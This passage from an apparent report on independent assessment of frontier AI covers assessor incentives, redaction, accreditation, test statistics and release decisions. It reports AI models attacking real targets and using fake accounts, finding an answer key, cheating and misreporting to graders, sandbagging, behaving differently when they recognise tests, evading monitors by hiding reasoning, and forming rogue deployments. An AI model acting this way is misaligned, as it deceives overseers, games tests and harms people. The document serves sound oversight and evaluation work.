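Checking one fifth of the work would therefore expose Tarn about 87% of the time. The transcripts would have to go straight from the test system to the second firm, so that neither Larch nor Tarn could remove any.

The method works less well for a judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is very low", because nobody knows the true risk and a second team can't measure it the way it could remeasure the smoke from a chimney. If a fund paid reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer, they might just learn to predict each other's opinions. The second reviewer would also need the same confidential material as the first, which makes a leak more likely.

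Random assignment needs enough assessors to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the factories, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. A random draw could also assign an organisation that specialises in testing for scheming to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Drawing within each speciality would avoid that, but some specialities may have only one or two candidates.

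A regulator also enforced the audit requirement in Gujarat, and a factory that submitted no audit risked closure. Much of the deepest assessment of frontier models, however, depends on the developer's agreement, so a developer that disliked its assigned assessor could withdraw.

The auditors in Gujarat invented numbers, but there is no comparable evidence that assessors of frontier models do. Repeating the measurements would not catch the more likely problems with AI assessments, which are a narrow scope, softened wording and awkward details withheld from the public.

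### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is a well-documented example of these milder pressures. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

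None of the companies had the right to approve METR's public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

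Each company could also leave the study before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. Each could have METR remove or anonymise non-public information about it. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without a note.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. This influenced the design of the study, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

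An assessor should leave out claims it cannot defend, so that part of the admission is not troubling. The missing comparisons matter more, because a customer choosing among four developers would want to know which one monitors its agents worst. Letting companies leave silently could distort the results further, because a company that expects embarrassing findings has the strongest reason to leave, and readers who see four names in the report cannot tell whether the study began with five.

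METR could solve this problem simply by announcing the participants at the start and saying afterwards if one had left, without giving the reason. Some companies might then refuse to join, but the public would at least know who had finished. A fixed publication schedule would also help, because a missing report would give readers reason to ask what had happened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It also recommends a clear escalation mechanism, which means deciding in advance whom evaluators will tell if the company ignores a serious finding.

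### Veto and redaction in October 2026

By October, Anthropic's agreements with METR differed widely from one another:

| Work by METR | Could Anthropic stop publication? | What could Anthropic remove? | What could METR disclose about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment argument, 20 October | Yes | Any part of the review | It stated that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic and the review published with it, 5 November | The published summary of terms mentions only redaction | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether findings depended on it significantly |
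| Work by the team with employee-like access, announced 15 October | No | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether METR considers a removal justified |

The veto applied to a review published five days after Anthropic announced a new arrangement with no veto. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun the review under the older terms and expected different terms for future work. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

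Even when a developer doesn't veto a review, its power to do so can affect what readers learn, because they see only the reviews it lets through. If assessors write six favourable and four critical reviews of a developer, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones, 86% of the published reviews (six of seven) are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews written. An assessor may also write more cautiously when the developer can block publication. Nothing suggests that this happened in October, but outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

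METR begins each of these reviews with a redaction statement, a public note on whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. In the November statement, METR warned of heavy redactions and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even with such a warning, readers cannot check a conclusion that depends on redacted evidence.

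Anthropic withheld the redacted material from members of parliament as well as from ordinary readers. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to the company on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about rivals may be genuine, but a developer that can refuse even a confidential reading by an elected committee decides who may check its assessor. A compromise would be to let a second assessor, chosen by the committee, read the full report on Anthropic's premises.

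### Standards, accreditation and an overseer

Firms that sell assurance want common rules for assessors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if such rules became compulsory. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord of September commits developers to outside assessment but does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet this commitment with assessments of very different quality.

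Desai wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Their reports should state what they left out. Desai also warns that a firm may not be objective about safeguards it helped design. These are good rules, and Tarn's arrangement with Larch would look worse under them because Tarn would have to disclose its security contract. But they would still let the developer choose and pay the assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

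Accreditation would formally test whether an assessor meets such rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to examine information security without qualifying to test for biological risks. Buyers could then more easily recognise incompetent firms.

One objection is that the science may not be ready. Cotra argues that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI would try to escape human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. An accreditor could confirm that a firm had followed a procedure without knowing whether the procedure worked. For now, accreditation makes more sense for security, record-keeping and products like Larch's agent than for judging the risk of losing control of AI.

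The UK government's assurance roadmap begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, which could later lead to professional certification. This could help British buyers tell good certificates from bad ones. But relevant degrees and official certificates did little to protect Gujarat's auditors from pressure to please their clients, and a voluntary code would do even less for assessors whose income depends on pleasing a client.

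There is also a shortage of people to certify. The US government agency NTIA reviewed public comments and, in *Ecosystem Requirements*, called for more investment in training students in fields such as applied statistics. Such training would take years to produce experienced assessors.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an assessor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Their model is the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies under a 2002 law. It decides who may carry out audits, and it investigates and fines auditors.

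An overseer could order repeat checks like those in Gujarat, and assessors would have something to lose if they wrote a lenient report. However, companies still hire their own financial auditors under the PCAOB's oversight. When Duflo and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. An AI overseer would also need staff who could recognise a bad assessment, and would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts as assessors and developers do.

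### Taking the money and the choice away from developers

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a more radical change. Under this plan, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign one to each job, so a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the system. As in Gujarat, the developer would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly.

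Developers opt in, and those expecting a bad report have the most reason to stay out. If several large developers left together, the clearinghouse would lose much of its income. It would also be part of the federal government, and Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. An administration that favoured a company could press the clearinghouse to find it a friendly auditor. Compulsory fees and a public record of every assignment would reduce both problems.

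A pooled fund could avoid government control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes one with independent managers. To qualify for money, assessors would need a record of red-teaming and strong security. The fund would keep an evolving list of approved methods. Funding alone is not enough, according to the plan, which also recommends rules for the whole profession and the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must approve important decisions.

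METR's experience supports that concession. It took no money from the four companies in its study, but its need for good relations with them still shaped the study. A fund can pay an assessor's salaries, but only the developer can grant access to its offices and unreleased models. As long as that access depends on goodwill, the developer has leverage over assessors it does not pay. Pooled funding would be more effective if participating developers also signed a contract that guaranteed the assessor's access and could not be cancelled over an unwelcome finding.

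Small companies could try this without waiting for Congress. Suppose Larch and five competitors each pay £12,000 a year to the association of online shops. For each company, the association picks a testing firm at random, pays it £10,000, and uses the remaining £2,000 to have a second firm reread a fifth of the transcripts. The association also decides what the tests cover, so they include vouchers. If a company leaves, the association tells its members.

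### Staff who change sides

An assessor may be lenient with a company they hope to work for, or slow to see faults in a system they helped build. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between assessors and AI companies, in either direction.

This rule could leave a small field short of assessors. If 200 people could do a type of assessment and 20 of them moved between developers and assessors each year, a two-year ban on all such work would exclude 40 people, a fifth of the field, at any time. It might also discourage a developer's best safety researchers from becoming assessors, although they know where a company's weak points are likely to be.

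A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Former employees of a developer could assess other developers immediately but would have to wait two years before assessing their old employer. Assessors could not take a job with a company they had examined in the past year, and they would have to stop working on an assessment as soon as they began talking to the company under assessment about a job. These rules would not affect the friendships and shared offices that Gyges criticises, but the assessing organisation can keep people with close personal ties off the team and publish the ties that remain.

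## How much a test result proves

An assessor with good access and no stake in the outcome can still read too much into a result. Suppose Tarn presses Larch's agent for a forbidden refund in 300 conversations, and the agent refuses every time. Larch can fairly claim that the agent probably gives way in fewer than 1 in 100 such conversations, but not that it never does. Even the weaker claim depends on how Tarn ran the test.

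### The limit behind a clean result

Say the agent gives way in a share p of conversations like these. It then refuses in any one of them with probability 1 − p, and in n separate conversations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is therefore the one at which

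(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 conversations, the limit is 0.99%. The shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A tester who always calculates limits this way will set them too low no more than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that Larch's own rate is below 1%. A shop owner who has already seen three similar agents fail has good reason to be less than 95% confident of that.

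Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm each failure could do. If 2,000 customers a month press for a forbidden refund, 1% means 20 refunds and a loss of at most £2,000, which some shops would accept. An agent that could cut off a hospital's electricity would need a far lower rate. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, Tarn would need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one failed. If each trial were an eight-hour hacking task, 30,000 trials would take 240,000 hours.

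A test with some failures also puts an upper limit on the long-run failure rate, though the formula is longer. Version 3.2 of Larch's agent gave way three times in 1,000 conversations and so met the criterion of no more than five. But at 95% confidence, its long-run rate could have been as high as 7.7 in 1,000. Larch could have shown with the same confidence that the rate was below 5 in 1,000 only if the agent had given way no more than once. The criterion should therefore state whether the maximum of five in 1,000 applies to the test result or to the long-run rate.

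### Attackers, new tools and repeated scripts

The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and that they are independent, meaning that one trial's outcome does not help predict another's. Real tests often violate both assumptions.

The hours of skilled effort needed to bypass a system are a more useful measure against attackers than a failure rate, because attackers do not choose their messages at random. Suppose only 1 phrasing in 10,000 gets a forbidden refund. Tarn would probably miss it, and its estimate would still be right for ordinary customers. But a customer can keep trying until a phrasing works and then post it online, and everyone who copies it will get a refund. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that UK AISI had tested could still be bypassed. The time its testers needed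 to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations.

Giving an agent new tools also makes its real use differ from the trials. If Tarn tested an agent that could only pay refunds, the 1% limit does not apply when the agent issues vouchers.

Repeated scripts break independence. Tarn might write ten scripts and run each 30 times. If the agent always reacts to a given script in the same way, Tarn has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Usually the answers to one script are similar without being identical. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per script and r is the correlation between them. With 30 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conversations are worth about 44:

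300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

The limit is then between 6% and 7%. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts, because answers within them are not fully independent. That works when a test has produced some failures, but resampling a test with no failures only produces more results with no failures, so Tarn would do better to write 300 different scripts.

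### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A single such run would prove that the model can behave this way. If none of the 43 runs had included such actions, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%.

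The 21% rate (nine in 43) does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it applies to its general-release models, and the institute had given the model internet access. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that, for tests in general, a finding that a model can do something still holds if the model behaves differently elsewhere, but a finding about how often it does so becomes much weaker.

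In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's attacks in a test as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model wrote about simulations. To examine a developer's possible objection that such a failure should not count if the model believed its victims were simulated, they recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

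Assessors still have to check that a failure is real. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a review of cases that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had described numbers that differed from those in its code. Checking a positive finding may take an afternoon, but 300 clean trials cannot prove that a failure is impossible, however carefully they are checked.

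### Low scores and weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. If testers do it badly, a capable model gets a low score. The model may lack a tool it needs, refuse the task or stop too early. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic says one limitation of its August risk report is that its models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

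The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. Testers who let it try once will most likely record a failure. A criminal who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard a middling result can be to interpret. Participants worked on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the findings from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also ran into significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model, so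 better software might have led to better reports.

Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. METR had criticised this kind of self-reported estimate in May. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next biology threshold, but wants the company to state what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Both criticisms are fair, the first because a threshold without a number leaves the developer free to decide after each modest increase that it was not enough.

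A report of a low score should list the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and show how much the score rose with the last improvement to each. If doubling the attempts raised the score from 12 solved tasks to 17, the testers have not found the model's limit.

### Tests that measure something else

A test called "refund resistance" might count the conversations in which Larch's agent writes "I can't refund this". If the agent sometimes writes that sentence and pays anyway, the test measures politeness. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate three ways in which a test can mislead:

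- **Construct validity** is about whether the test measures the intended property. Counting sentences instead of payments fails here.
- **Ecological validity** is about whether the test setting is close enough to real use. Tarn's testers write tidy English, while real customers send photographs and half-finished sentences.
- **Inference validity** is about which conclusions follow from the measurements. Even a perfect refund test would not show that the agent keeps customers' addresses private.

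A test may not fully measure the ability it is meant to measure. Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find information on the web, is an example. According to Anthropic's March 2026 incident report, as summarised by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. This took considerable skill in web research, so the score was still informative. But a company that wanted to know whether the model could research a question without an answer key would have learned less than the score suggested.

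Small differences in wording can change a test result. In UK AISI's work on sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test that used only questions would give a misleading figure for users who make statements.

### How often models recognise a test

Opus 4.6 found the answer key because it recognised the test. By late 2026, such evaluation awareness had become common in the most capable models. UK AISI reported on 2 December that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, includes the same figure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning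 that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It had in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to system card figures reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

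Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of those from a destructive coding test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while doing the task.

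Whether a model recognizes a test matters only if that changes what it does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. When peralice added one line saying that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

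OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. For example, an agent that believes Tarn is testing friendliness may pay a refund that it would refuse a real customer.

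A developer therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount from every good score. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but little or nothing about whether recognising them made its behaviour look better or worse. Without that information, the 43% figure is a reason to be less confident, but readers cannot tell in which direction to correct.

### What recognition does to a clean result

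Suppose a model behaves well in 300 trials, but in 288 of them (96%) it considers that it might be in a test. If those 288 trials were no evidence of how it behaves in real use, only the other 12 would count, and the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit on its failure rate of 22% instead of 1%.

This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it always does. It is also too generous, because the model may have recognised some of the remaining 12 trials as tests without saying so. The 300 trials alone therefore cannot establish how much evidence they provide.

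Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. One model might behave well in every test and badly in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the measurements come from each setting, both models score 50%, and running more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them.

They also show how a reassuring test result can mislead. In their example, a test finds that a model schemes in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognises a test, the rate in real use is about 25%, and the claim is false.

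The same doubt affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or better recognition of tests. In earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, which created the same difficulty.

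### Evidence that relies less on good behaviour in tests

Assessors can directly measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, its covert behaviour increased, and when they inserted such reasoning, the behaviour decreased. A clean result deserves more trust if it holds under these interventions.

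Real use is another source of evidence. Hsu and Arnesen have started to track the gap between models' behavior in tests and in production, which can show how well a developer's tests have predicted behavior so far. Before a release, though, a developer has such data only for older models and for the new model's internal use. Tools that read a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't write this down, but someone has to validate those tools first.

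Safeguards outside the model are easier to check. Tarn can test Larch's £100 cap with a simple script that requests £101, and the payment software does not detect that it is being tested. Records of training and past incidents also help if the company has kept them honestly. The AI Assurance Levels address how far an assessor can rely on the company's honesty.

### Four levels of assurance

In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, each AI Assurance Level (AAL) adds access and removes assumptions:

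| Level | Access and time | Scope | What auditors assume | Resistance to deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; requests to several versions, visible reasoning, a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | The company's statements are largely true | Would miss any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to model internals, test logs, records of computing power, interviews across departments | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Would catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
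| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, records and relevant staff | All the company's activities | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Would catch most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | The whole company, including any hidden computing | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Would catch even fairly small secret training runs |

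In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with substantial investment and a lot of luck with the technology. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

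METR had more access during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic than an AAL-1 audit involves, but it studied only one question, the speed of AI research. An AAL-2 audit would also rerun a sample of the company's safety tests, attack its safeguards and check that the audited models are the ones in use. METR's assessment is better described as deep evidence on a narrow subject than as a complete AAL-2 audit.

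The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic's offices in October have access that could in time support a higher level. AAL-3 would still require a commitment of several years, authority to examine anything, and funding from someone other than the audited company. METR already meets the funding condition, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The levels mostly concern deception by the company. An honest company can give its auditors everything they ask for and still have a model that behaves differently in tests. AAL-2 covers part of this, because auditors at that level use model internals to look for sandbagging. A reader should still ask separately how the auditors dealt with evaluation awareness.

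### Limited and reasonable assurance in accounting

Accountants have long used two levels of assurance, which ISAE 3000, the standard behind the scheme of claim, criteria, evidence and conclusion, calls reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, such as "in our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

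Brundage and colleagues borrow the word "limited" for AAL-1, and their sample conclusion for that level has the same negative form. In it, the auditors had three weeks and an ordinary interface, and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is positive. In that one, the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

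AAL-2 is still weaker than reasonable assurance on a company's accounts in one important way, because AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. A financial auditor has to look for material errors caused by fraud as well as by mistakes, although a clever fraud may escape detection. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

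The two systems also serve different needs. In accounting, the level describes how much work supports a particular claim, so Tarn could in principle give reasonable assurance that the £100 cap works and only limited assurance that customers cannot talk the agent into smaller forbidden refunds. An AAL combines confidence with breadth, so a very reliable check of one small claim doesn't clearly fit any level. The accountants' approach is more useful for a product like Larch's. A frontier developer's customers also need to know how broad the assessment was, because the serious problem may be in a system that nobody examined.

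### Whether the methods can keep pace

Faster releases and rising costs are putting pressure on assessors. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that the price of computing was squeezing evaluators as models' abilities became harder to measure. *Loss of Oversight*, published that May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigations might become more difficult.

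UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides some test evidence for this worry. The institute found that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest of them would have taken a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could manage. An assessor learns less from reading a model's reasoning as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

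There are also reasons for optimism. Brundage and colleagues think research could make the higher levels feasible. They write that automation could also make audits cheaper, although using more computing power on audits as the stakes rise may cancel out the saving. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Universal jailbreaks now take longer to find, which shows that safeguards have improved.

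The pessimists have the stronger argument about claims that set an upper limit on what a model can do or predict what it would do when nobody is testing it. For many other claims, the methods can probably keep up with more capable models. Checking who has the password to Larch's instructions, for example, does not get harder as the model improves. When tests can no longer set an upper limit on a dangerous ability, a developer can assume that the model has it and test the safeguards instead. This works best against human attackers. If the model itself might try to get round the safeguards, it may recognise that test too.

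## How findings enter the decision to release

A finding can change a release only if it reaches the person who can stop the launch while there is still time to act. It also helps if that person has agreed beforehand what would stop it. Suppose Larch plans to release version 4.0 of its agent on the last Monday in June. Tarn's test might affect the release like this:

1. In April, Larch and the association of online shops write down the criterion: the agent may give way in at most 5 of 1,000 conversations, or the release waits.
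2. Three weeks before the launch, Tarn reports a finding. The agent gave way 14 times, 11 of them to testers who claimed to be the shop's manager.
3. Tarn rates the finding as serious, because anyone can copy the trick. Larch may dispute the rating in writing but cannot change it.
4. Larch responds within three days. It accepts the finding and names the engineer who will deal with it.
5. The engineer fixes the cause. Managers now have to log in, and the agent ignores anyone who merely claims to be one.
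6. Tarn retests the agent with 1,000 new conversations, since Larch could have tuned it to the old ones. The agent gives way twice. Tarn also sends 200 honest refund requests to make sure that the fix has not made the agent refuse people it should pay.
7. Larch's product manager decides to release the agent, with a cap of £50 instead of £100 for the first fortnight.
8. The product manager records the reasons on one page: the finding, the retest, any objections from colleagues, and what would make Larch withdraw the version.

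Larch sets the criterion in April because by June it will badly want to launch. Developers of frontier models face the same temptation to loosen their capability thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. thezvi accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing rules when a release is pending. Larch could adopt a simple version of this by allowing itself to change the criterion for the next release, but never for the one Tarn is testing.

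Fixing a problem and retesting the model take time, and developers have often left little. According to dates miclchen collected, METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview ended three days before the model's release in September 2024. UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended four days before the launch, and those four days included a weekend. Assessors can report problems as they find them, so the developers may have known some results earlier. Still, three or four days is enough time to add a filter or postpone the launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and have an outsider test it again.

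### Four degrees of force

How much Larch has to do about Tarn's 14 failures depends on what the two have agreed:

| Force of the finding | What Larch must do | How the faulty version could still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Larch ignores the report |
| Duty to answer in writing | Tell the shops before the release whether it accepts the finding, and why | Larch gives a poor reason and nobody objects |
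| Condition of release | Wait until a retest meets the criterion | The criterion was too weak to begin with |
| Veto | Wait until Tarn agrees, even if the retest meets every criterion | Tarn misjudges the risk |

A condition and a veto can both stop a launch, but a veto gives the assessor more discretion. Under a condition, Tarn counts failures and compares the total with a number that everyone knew in April. With a veto, Tarn could also stop the release because of a danger nobody had foreseen in April, or because Tarn is too cautious. A government's power to block a release is a veto backed by law.

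Requiring Larch to answer the findings takes little work and is probably underrated. Larch still decides whether to release, but a shop that loses money in July to people posing as managers can look up what Larch wrote about that risk in June. This only works if Larch has to send its answer to someone outside the company.

Larch also needs a reason to keep its promise. If only Larch knows about the condition, it can drop the condition without anyone noticing. A contract under which the shops stop paying for the agent if Larch breaks the condition would be harder to ignore.

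### What a test is worth

The value of a test depends on whether anyone obeys it. Suppose a release is worth 5, in millions of pounds, if the system is sound, and −100 if it has a serious flaw. The chance of such a flaw is 4%, and withholding the system is worth 0. Releasing it untested is then worth, on average,

0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8

Now suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound systems, and the developer withholds the system after any alarm. The average value rises to

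0.96 × 0.95 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.20 × 100 = 3.76

The test therefore adds 2.96, so a developer should be willing to pay up to that much for it. If the developer acts on only half of the alarms, chosen at random, the test adds half as much.

If the launch date stays the same whatever the test result, the average value stays at 0.8 and the test adds nothing to the decision. The test may still help the developer prepare its support staff or fix the flaw soon after the launch. But before a test starts, a developer that wants to use it in a release decision should be able to name a result that would delay the launch.

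In this example, 60% of alarms are false. Out of 1,000 such systems, 40 have a flaw, and the test raises an alarm for 32 of them and for 48 of the 960 sound ones. Withholding a system after an alarm is still correct, because releasing it has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 100, or −37.

If the flaw would do damage of 5 instead of 100, releasing after an alarm is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or +1, so the developer does better to release. With these error rates, stopping the release makes sense only if the damage exceeds 7.5. A rule that every adverse finding must stop a release would therefore do harm where the flaws are minor.

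### Who decides under published safety frameworks

A safety framework should make clear who decides how to act on a finding, but many do not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

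Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final say or a veto at the twelve companies they assessed. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The percentages depend on a demanding benchmark from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. They also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause after a bad result has not committed to doing anything. This vague wording is a more solid finding than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

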